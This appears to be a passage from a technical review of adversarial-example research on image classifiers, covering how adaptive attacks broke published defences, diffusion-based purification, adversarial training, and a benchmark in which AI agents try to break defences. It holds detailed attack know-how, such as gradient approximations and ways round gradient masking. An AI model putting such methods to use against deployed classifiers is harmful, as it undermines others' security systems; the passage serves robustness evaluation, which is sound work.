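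The cause was a sequence of operations in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. The defence combined several networks and passed their outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and then the logarithm in the loss. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the extra logarithm and switched to Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts reduced accuracy to below 5%.

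Random search can succeed for a simpler reason than gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random perturbations on a classifier built from generative models, and its accuracy on MNIST dropped below 50%. They then found that the classifier's randomness made it misclassify an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model got it wrong.

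Testing a model against many attacks shows little if they all fail for the same reason. Tramèr and colleagues note that the basic iterative method, PGD and PGD with momentum are nearly the same attack, so a defence that stops one will probably stop the others. An attack may also fail because of how it was implemented. Cinà and colleagues traced the large differences between attack libraries to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Before trusting a failed attack as evidence of robustness, a tester should therefore run the same code on an undefended model, where it should reduce accuracy to nearly zero.

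### The record of broken defences

Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences at a time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces this pattern back to Carlini and Wagner, who in 2017 evaded all ten detectors they tested. A detector tries to reject adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly.

A later detector, which Tramèr and colleagues broke, shows why this approach is fragile. It adds random noise to an input and checks whether the logits change in an unusual way. PGD produces unusually confident answers, while smallest-perturbation attacks stop near the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the answer. Both patterns are easy to spot, but adversarial inputs need not have either. Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations that gave the image the same logits as an ordinary picture from another class. The detector's developers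 had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. Matching logits cut this to 17%, and also averaging over the noise cut it to zero.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the papers that claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the nine masked gradients:

| Defence | Form of masking | Dataset | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
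|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Randomly switched-off neurons | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

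The paper that proposed random resizing and padding reported 32.8% accuracy and dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero using Expectation over Transformation (EOT), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs. Defense-GAN was the one defence they only partly broke. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the team could not reduce their accuracy below the claimed level.

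Thermometer encoding shows how masking can undermine adversarial training. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. As a warning sign, a transfer attack had already reduced the 80% to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then reduced accuracy to 30% by using a smooth stand-in for the encoding in their attack. This was well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

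By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, but the attacks were often inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from major conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Developers had often reused an attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own defence. One defence compressed each image with a Fourier-type transform to remove the effect of a few altered pixels, and its developers tested it with perturbations computed on the unprotected classifier. The transform was fully differentiable, and when Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through it, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

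Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

### Breaking k-winners-take-all

K-winners-take-all masks gradients by design. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest outputs (the top 10% in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions change in jumps.

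Tramèr and colleagues started with ordinary PGD at a budget of 8/255, using 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They plotted the difference between the logits along a random direction from an image. The difference stayed level, jumped to a new value and stayed level again, within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus gives no information about the next.

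The attack therefore needed the average gradient over a wider area, which the team estimated at each of 100 steps from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. This reduced accuracy from the reported 13.1% to zero for an ordinary network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

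The original paper relied on transfer attacks to rule out gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks cannot refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy. A gradient-free attack on the defended model itself would have been a better check.

### What AutoAttack misses

RobustBench lists a different k-winners-take-all model, with 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The lowest known accuracy for that model is 7.40%, reached with one run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. AutoAttack already includes both attacks, but the model's loss surface is so jagged that each run depends heavily on luck, so more restarts find more errors.

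For MeanSparse, more runs of the same attacks would not have been enough. MeanSparse modifies a network that has already had adversarial training by replacing features close to their average with the average itself. Small changes to those features then have no effect, so the gradient through them is zero. The adaptive attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
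| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest model | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appears to improve the two models by 1.6 and 1.0 points. With the adaptive attack, MeanSparse makes them 0.6 and 2.1 points worse. These differences are small, but improvements near the top of the ranking are often no larger.

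Gradient masking may also affect models without unusual components. The literature review *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings. It also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. This attack changes how it handles the loss when one term's gradient is much larger than another's.

### Breaking "Ensemble everything everywhere"

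A more recent defence looked convincing even to specialists. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. The model makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise to each, and predicts the class from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and uses the third-highest result for each class.

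The defence also had interpretable gradients. Optimising a blank image for "cat" produced cat-like features, as often happens with robust models. This suggested that the gradients were useful and that the model relied on the same features as people.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original evaluation. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Much of it became smooth when they held the random choices fixed, so the randomness was part of the problem. They also used a check by Zimmermann and colleagues that works like a positive control. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image is sure to have an adversarial image nearby, then runs the original attack, so any failure must be due to the attack. The original attack succeeded only 60%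 of the time on this check.

They then built a stronger attack in stages. The figures are robust accuracies at 8/255 on 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging, more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

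Replacing CrossMax strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbations on a copy of the model that averaged its layers' predictions instead, then tested them on the real defence. CrossMax had been blocking the gradient while adding little robustness. Increasing the number of EOT runs per step helped up to about 100, with no consistent improvement beyond that.

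The AutoAttack figure for CIFAR-10 is below the published 72% because the team trained its models with the public code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used larger models, trained them for longer, and not released them. The attack therefore did not test the strongest version directly, but the same CrossMax rule and randomness would be obstacles there too. Robust models often have interpretable gradients, but this model had them without being robust, so they are poor evidence of robustness.

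The attackers' first version also had a bug, which allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget because each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Fort found the error, and the team now saves the perturbed images to disk and uses a separate program to check their size and run the original defence on them. Anyone claiming to have broken a defence can do the same.

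### Can AI agents do the testing?

If breaking a defence mostly means applying known techniques with care, an AI agent might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this. The team started from 612,495 papers and used a simple text classifier, a language model and manual checks to select 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The team then added 24 simplified defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be easy to read and analyse.

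An agent receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed versions of the images. It breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half the clean accuracy. The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives these results:

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
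| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The March 2025 version shows where the agents got stuck. They worked in four steps: run the model, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, then attack it with PGD. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these steps on 31, 22, 13 and 11 respectively. Many defences altered the image with complicated Python code that the agent could not make differentiable. When a component had no obvious smooth substitute, the agent sometimes invented a useless one, such as a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they all kept calling functions that version lacked.

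Messy code probably does not explain the whole gap between 87% and 37%. The real set includes models adversarially trained with methods such as TRADES and AWP. On RobustBench, such models keep more than half of their clean accuracy against the best known attacks. Even an expert might not be able to break them by the benchmark's definition, so a perfect agent would probably score well below 100%.

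The agents missed attacks that people had found. On "Ensemble everything everywhere", the best agent lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%. But on k-winners-take-all, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%. Published attacks on some of these defences may have been in the models' training data, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results.

The published scores stop at Claude Opus 4, which is several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but that the agents did much worse without those methods to build on.

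## Testing defences that clean the input with a generative model

Purification defends a classifier by first passing every image through a generative model, hoping to remove any perturbation. Athalye and colleagues broke one early version, PixelDefend, and partly broke another, Defense-GAN. Researchers later revived the idea with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. DiffPure's published robustness has fallen steeply as testers have learned to handle the memory its gradients need and the randomness of its outputs.

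### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure starts by mixing the image x with random noise z:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.90, so by the formula the image keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually put pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.32 is about 41 of the 255 brightness steps, or about five times an L∞ budget of 8 steps. A diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

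The noise should be strong enough to mask the perturbation but not so strong that it erases the object. Nie and colleagues proved that as the noise increases, the distribution of attacked images becomes more like that of clean images. In their tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as they added noise, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

The diffusion model is trained on clean images, without using the attack or the classifier, so a defender can put it in front of an existing classifier without retraining either model. But its training images need to be similar to the ones the classifier handles. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by a diffusion model trained on pictures of food. Robust accuracy was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% when the diffusion model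 was trained on CIFAR-10.

The proof concerns whole distributions, and Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that it does not guarantee that a particular image returns to its own class. Purification can also move an image further from the original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that the average L2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it.

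Yuezhang and Wei propose a different explanation for the robustness. They took many slightly altered versions of one image and purified them all with the same random noise. The purified images were far from the original but close to one another, and the radius of the group shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. For a given draw of noise, purification therefore cuts the effect of a perturbation to about a quarter. Diffusion models that shrank the group more also added more robustness when the noise was fixed.

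### Computing the gradient through every step

A white-box attack has to backpropagate through the purifier as well as the classifier. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps of a 2 GB diffusion model can take 25 GB. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, filled 40 GB with 20 steps of a smaller model.

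Testers first turned to approximations:

- BPDA computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the denoising path. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.
- The surrogate process of Lee and Kim removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps and backpropagates through those.

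Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient by spending time to save memory:

1. Run the whole purifier, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Classify the purified image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Load the saved image and noise for the last denoising step, and rerun that step alone with its intermediate results in memory.
4. Use the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the step, then discard the intermediate results.
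5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 for each earlier step, until the gradient reaches the attacked image.

The rerun must use the saved noise, because fresh noise would produce a different step and the wrong gradient. A CIFAR-10 image takes up about 12 kilobytes, so saving one per step uses almost no memory. Du and colleagues tested checkpointing on a purifier with up to 1,500 steps. It used a constant amount of graphics memory and took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, which ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

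*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used checkpointing on purifiers two years before Du and colleagues did. *ADBM* (2024) criticised an even earlier checkpointing attack for using too few attack steps or averaging too few runs.

### Scoring a model that changes its answer

DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, so the same image can get different labels. Yuezhang and Wei found that this noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as small changes to the input did. Averaging the gradient over 20 runs gives the attack a steadier direction, but the tester still has to decide when an attack counts as successful.

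Counting an attack as successful at the first wrong answer exaggerates its success rate. Suppose the defended model labels an image correctly in 90% of runs. Over 100 attack steps, it would almost certainly make at least one mistake, even if the perturbation had no effect. Scoring the final image with a single run removes this bias, but the result still depends partly on chance.

Du and colleagues save the attacked image, purify it 50 times and average the logits. Because the image is saved, the tester can repeat the scoring without repeating the attack. Averaging the logits resembles taking a majority vote. A vote over 50 runs is correct about 90% of the time if 60% of single runs are correct, but nearly always wrong if only 40% are.

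Attacking the same 60 images three times gave robust accuracies from 48.3% to 58.3% with one scoring run per image, and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. The average with 50 runs was 56.7%, which is 15 percentage points higher than the result of the same kind of attack on 510 images, so repeated runs do not replace a large test set.

### DiffPure's falling score

The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same classifier architecture. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss that pushes the purifier's intermediate images away from their normal path. Du and colleagues classify it as a surrogate attack and quote its result.

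| Test | Attack | Gradient | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate process | 90.07% | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | Extra loss | Approximate | 87.50% | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues, 1 scoring run | Auto-PGD | Exact | 89.00% | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, 50 scoring runs | Auto-PGD | Exact | 93.33% | 42.75% |

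The large fall in accuracy in 2023 required both a better gradient and a different attack. Lee and Kim's PGD attack left 74.38% accuracy with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the surrogate gradient. AutoAttack, which works poorly against this much randomness, left 63.60% with the surrogate gradient.

The later fall from 46.88% to 42.75% is weaker evidence of progress. Du and colleagues tested 510 randomly chosen images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, and the earlier tests used other samples. Averaging 50 runs also changes the classifier, raising clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33%. With a single scoring run, exact gradients gave 45.69%, close to the results from 2023.

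Comparisons under the same scoring rule favour exact gradients more clearly. When Du and colleagues ran the surrogate process on their own 510 images and scored it with 50 runs, robust accuracy was 50.59%, compared with 41.76% for PGD with exact gradients. The two tests are not perfectly matched, because the surrogate test started from a lower clean accuracy of 87.06%. When they reran DiffAttack, robust accuracy was 61.57%, far above the published 46.88%, so the published figure may be largely due to how DiffAttack's developers counted successes.

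On ImageNet with a bound of 4/255, an attack using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier to 22%, compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues first reported. This test used only 100 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points.

An attacker who knows the random noise in advance does much better. Yuezhang and Wei cite a CIFAR-10 test in which fixing the noise reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 16.8%. That figure applies if an attacker can predict the random numbers. A service that draws secret noise for each image faces a weaker attacker, unless the attacker can keep resubmitting the image. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses a deterministic purifier and gives the attacker its random seed, so its evaluation doesn't depend on whether the attacker can predict the noise.

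### Results for other purifiers

Du and colleagues also tested DDPM purification, which uses a diffusion model with discrete time steps, and an energy-based purifier. An energy-based model gives natural images a low score, called the energy. The purifier makes 1,500 small moves towards lower energy and adds a little noise each time. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 50 scoring runs:

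| Purifier | Clean | L∞ 8/255, BPDA | L∞ 8/255, exact | L2 0.5, BPDA | L2 0.5, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% | 89.80% | 77.65% |
| DDPM | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% | 85.10% | 68.23% |
| Energy-based | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% | 73.13% | 41.76% |

BPDA made every purifier look far more robust than it was. The attack computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, but purification changes an image too much for that approximation to be useful.

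The 6.08% comes from a version of the energy-based defence that Du and colleagues trained with a smooth activation function to get a usable gradient. Each step of the defence follows the gradient of the energy, so an attack needs the derivative of that gradient. The published network used leaky ReLUs, which are piecewise linear and have a second derivative of zero, so exact gradients give the same attack as BPDA. The published version still scored 53.5% in their test, probably because of gradient masking. One way to check would be to compute perturbations on the smooth version and test them on the published one.

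Lee and Kim found similar gaps between attacks. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input image, had an accuracy of 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under their attack. Without the steering its accuracy was 38.44%, and with a stricter form of steering it was 6.88%. Staying close to the input raised accuracy on clean images but also brought back the perturbation.

### The defenders' reply

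After breaking DiffPure, Lee and Kim proposed their own purifier, which cleans the image eight times with increasing noise. It kept 55.82% accuracy under their attack. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, rather than designing one for it.

Nguyen and colleagues' NADD purifier adds much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the object recognisable, it pulls the image during denoising towards a random point at a limited distance from the input. The point must be close enough to preserve the object but not so close that it restores the perturbation. When the pull continued to the end of denoising, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero.

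NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so exact gradients fit in memory. It kept 59.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 runs per step. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66.01% under PGD. Nguyen and colleagues present NADD's 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255 as a record, but they measured it with AutoAttack. They leave attacks designed specifically for NADD to future work.

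Other recent purifiers have been tested against attacks of very different strength. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients. *MANI-Pure* (2025) used only 10 attack steps with 10 averaged runs, to save computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) was still using BPDA in October 2026 because exact gradients required too much computation, so its results are weak evidence of robustness to a stronger attacker. Even with exact gradients, a short attack can overstate a purifier's robustness. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, running an exact-gradient attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points, though on only 10 web pages.

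A norm-bounded test also leaves out subtle changes outside the bound. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack using smooth, low-frequency patterns and no norm bound reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10.

### Compression that keeps images realistic

Image compression is a cheaper way to clean an input, because it discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. Räber and colleagues tested learned compression models on ImageNet. Some of these models reproduce the original pixels as closely as possible, which tends to blur textures, while others invent plausible texture to make the result look natural. One model, CRDR, has an adjustable setting for realism. At 4/255, with a ResNet-50 classifier and 5,000 images, its robust accuracy depended on that setting and on the length of the attack:

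| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism preserved 31% of the clean accuracy after 400 steps, compared with 17% for low realism. Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic output stays close to the images the classifier learned from, and that the invented detail hides the perturbation. They consider CRDR about as robust as diffusion purifiers, but their comparison used the ten-step result, and accuracy fell by almost half with more steps.

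They also checked for gradient masking. Hyperprior, a compression model without the realism objective, kept 78.84% accuracy under PGD with exact gradients. Replacing those gradients with random noise made no real difference, so the gradients carried no useful information. When the team instead used gradients from a smooth network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.98%. For high-realism CRDR, exact gradients made a stronger attack than gradients from a substitute network at a perturbation bound of 4/255.

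Cleaning the input does not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for all of them. In Lee and Kim's tests, diffusion purification lowered the accuracy of one such classifier from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but their evaluation relied on the adjoint gradient.

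### The cost of attack and defence

An attack with 100 steps and 20 averaged runs purifies each image 2,000 times, and checkpointing reruns every denoising step during the backward pass. On the same hardware, Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image with exact gradients, 23 minutes with the adjoint method and 4 minutes with the surrogate process. At 18 minutes each, the full test set of 10,000 images would take 125 days, which is why the samples are small.

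The defender pays for every input, attacked or not. Nguyen and colleagues measured the time to purify one ImageNet image on an H100, a data-centre graphics card:

| Purifier | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| DiffPure | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim's eight passes | 46.98 |
| NADD | 1.08 |

A defender who averaged 50 runs, as Du and colleagues do when scoring, would need 50 times as much computation. Compression is far faster. On an older graphics card, CRDR took 1.5 seconds for 100 images, while the eight-pass purifier took over an hour.

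An attack's long running time hinders researchers more than it protects a classifier. A tester must attack hundreds of images to measure robust accuracy, but an attacker who needs to fool the classifier with only one can easily spare 18 minutes.

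## Training a model to resist the attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a classifier while it learns and training it to give the right answer on the attacked inputs. Unlike purification, which tries to clean the input, it changes the classifier itself. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training in 2014 with one-step attacks, and in 2017 Mądry and colleagues got much better results with PGD. Almost all the leading models on RobustBench use some form of it.

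### The min-max problem and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a realistic network, so the developer approximates it with an attack. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set the budget at 8/255 and trained as follows:

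1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, to raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights to lower that loss, discard the attacked images and return to line 1.

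The attack has to run again for every batch, because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Several restarts per batch would be wasteful, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

Line 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this. If the loss is smooth and the worst perturbation δ* is unique, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. A small change in the weights shifts δ* slightly, but the shift has almost no effect on the loss because δ* already maximises it.

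Suppose a model has one weight θ, the perturbation δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the loss is:

L = 1 + θδ − δ²/2

When the weight θ is 0.6, the worst perturbation is δ = 0.6 and the loss there is 1.18. With δ held at 0.6, the gradient with respect to θ is also 0.6, so lowering θ by 0.1 should lower the worst-case loss by about 0.06. At θ = 0.5, the worst perturbation is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.055 to 1.125. On the unperturbed image, where δ = 0, the gradient with respect to θ is zero, so ordinary training would leave θ unchanged.

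Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Rectified linear units make the loss slightly unsmooth, which rarely matters in practice. PGD may also stop at a local peak, which is a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues argue that the update still lowers the loss at that peak, and in their experiments the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. But a low loss under PGD does not prove that the true worst-case loss is low.

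Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. This figure follows from a rough count, with the compute for one forward pass as the unit. An ordinary step takes about three units, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the layers' inputs and their weights. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes about two units, and ten attack steps take about 20. The final update takes about six more if it uses both the clean and the attacked image, as theirs does. The total is about 26 units, almost nine times the three units of an ordinary step.

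### What the first networks learned

Mądry and colleagues trained a small network and one ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Small, on PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, on PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

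The wide network lost much less clean accuracy. On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD attacks they failed to learn and gave every digit the same label. A boundary that keeps a margin around every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, so the network needs more capacity to represent it.

Adversarial training also protects against many transfer attacks. When Mądry and colleagues computed seven-step PGD perturbations on a normally trained copy of the wide network, the adversarially trained network still classified 86.0% of the images correctly, barely below its clean accuracy. Perturbations from a second network that had also been trained against PGD reduced this to 64.2%, and a seven-step white-box attack reduced it to 50.0%. Testers who use transfer attacks against a robust model should therefore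 compute them on another robust model.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from the 45.8% they first reported to 44.04%. The next table shows some of the main advances since then. Its figures come from RobustBench and are the lowest robust accuracy found for each model. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is how many times wider they are than in the basic design.

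| Year | Main change | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training on PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images, larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
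| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still in first place in spring 2026. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 paper that surveyed RobustBench, found no model later than 2024 in this ranking. It names a MeanSparse model as the most robust, but only because it ranks by AutoAttack, which overstates that model's robustness.

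*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result that is not in the ranking, with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

### The TRADES loss

Plain adversarial training computes its loss only on attacked images. TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

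minimise over θ: the average of [L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) stands for the model's class probabilities, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the probabilities move under attack:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), summed over all classes i

The attack used in training searches for the perturbation that changes the probabilities most, whether or not the model's original answer was right. The constant β sets how much weight training gives to stability.

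In the earlier cat example, an attack moved the probabilities for cat, dog and ship from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. The cross-entropy on the clean image is 0.17, and the divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.54. With β = 5, the TRADES loss is 0.17 + 2.68 = 2.85. Plain adversarial training would use the cross-entropy on the attacked image, which is 1.05.

A larger β usually lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, but robust accuracy eventually stops improving. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%, peaking at β = 3. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for WideResNets, so the best setting depends on the architecture.

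### Where the gains came from

The ranking contains several pairs of models that differ mainly in one respect. The last row below comes from You and Lee, who trained the same network with both losses, and the others come from RobustBench.

| Change | Robust before | Robust after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra real images, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, extra real images | 62.76% | 65.87% |
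| ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images | 58.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, synthetic images | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| Weight averaging, WideResNet-34 variant | 61.56% | 62.54% |
| TRADES instead of the plain loss, ResNet-18 | 48.33% | 50.16% |

Extra images made the largest difference. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in training while keeping the network and the number of passes fixed. With only the real CIFAR-10 training images, robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85%. It rose to 73.77% with 90% synthetic images and 73.56% with synthetic images alone. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.16% to about 94%. The network was a vision transformer, which overfits small datasets easily, so the gain may be smaller for other designs.

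The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. The 2023 model in the ranking used half as many synthetic images as its 2021 predecessor, but they came from a better diffusion model. It scored 4.6 points higher, though other training settings changed too. Bartoldson and colleagues then used an even better generator and chose the network and dataset sizes from fitted scaling laws. One of their networks, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% using the same training compute as the 2023 model, compared with 70.69% for that model, which has 267 million parameters.

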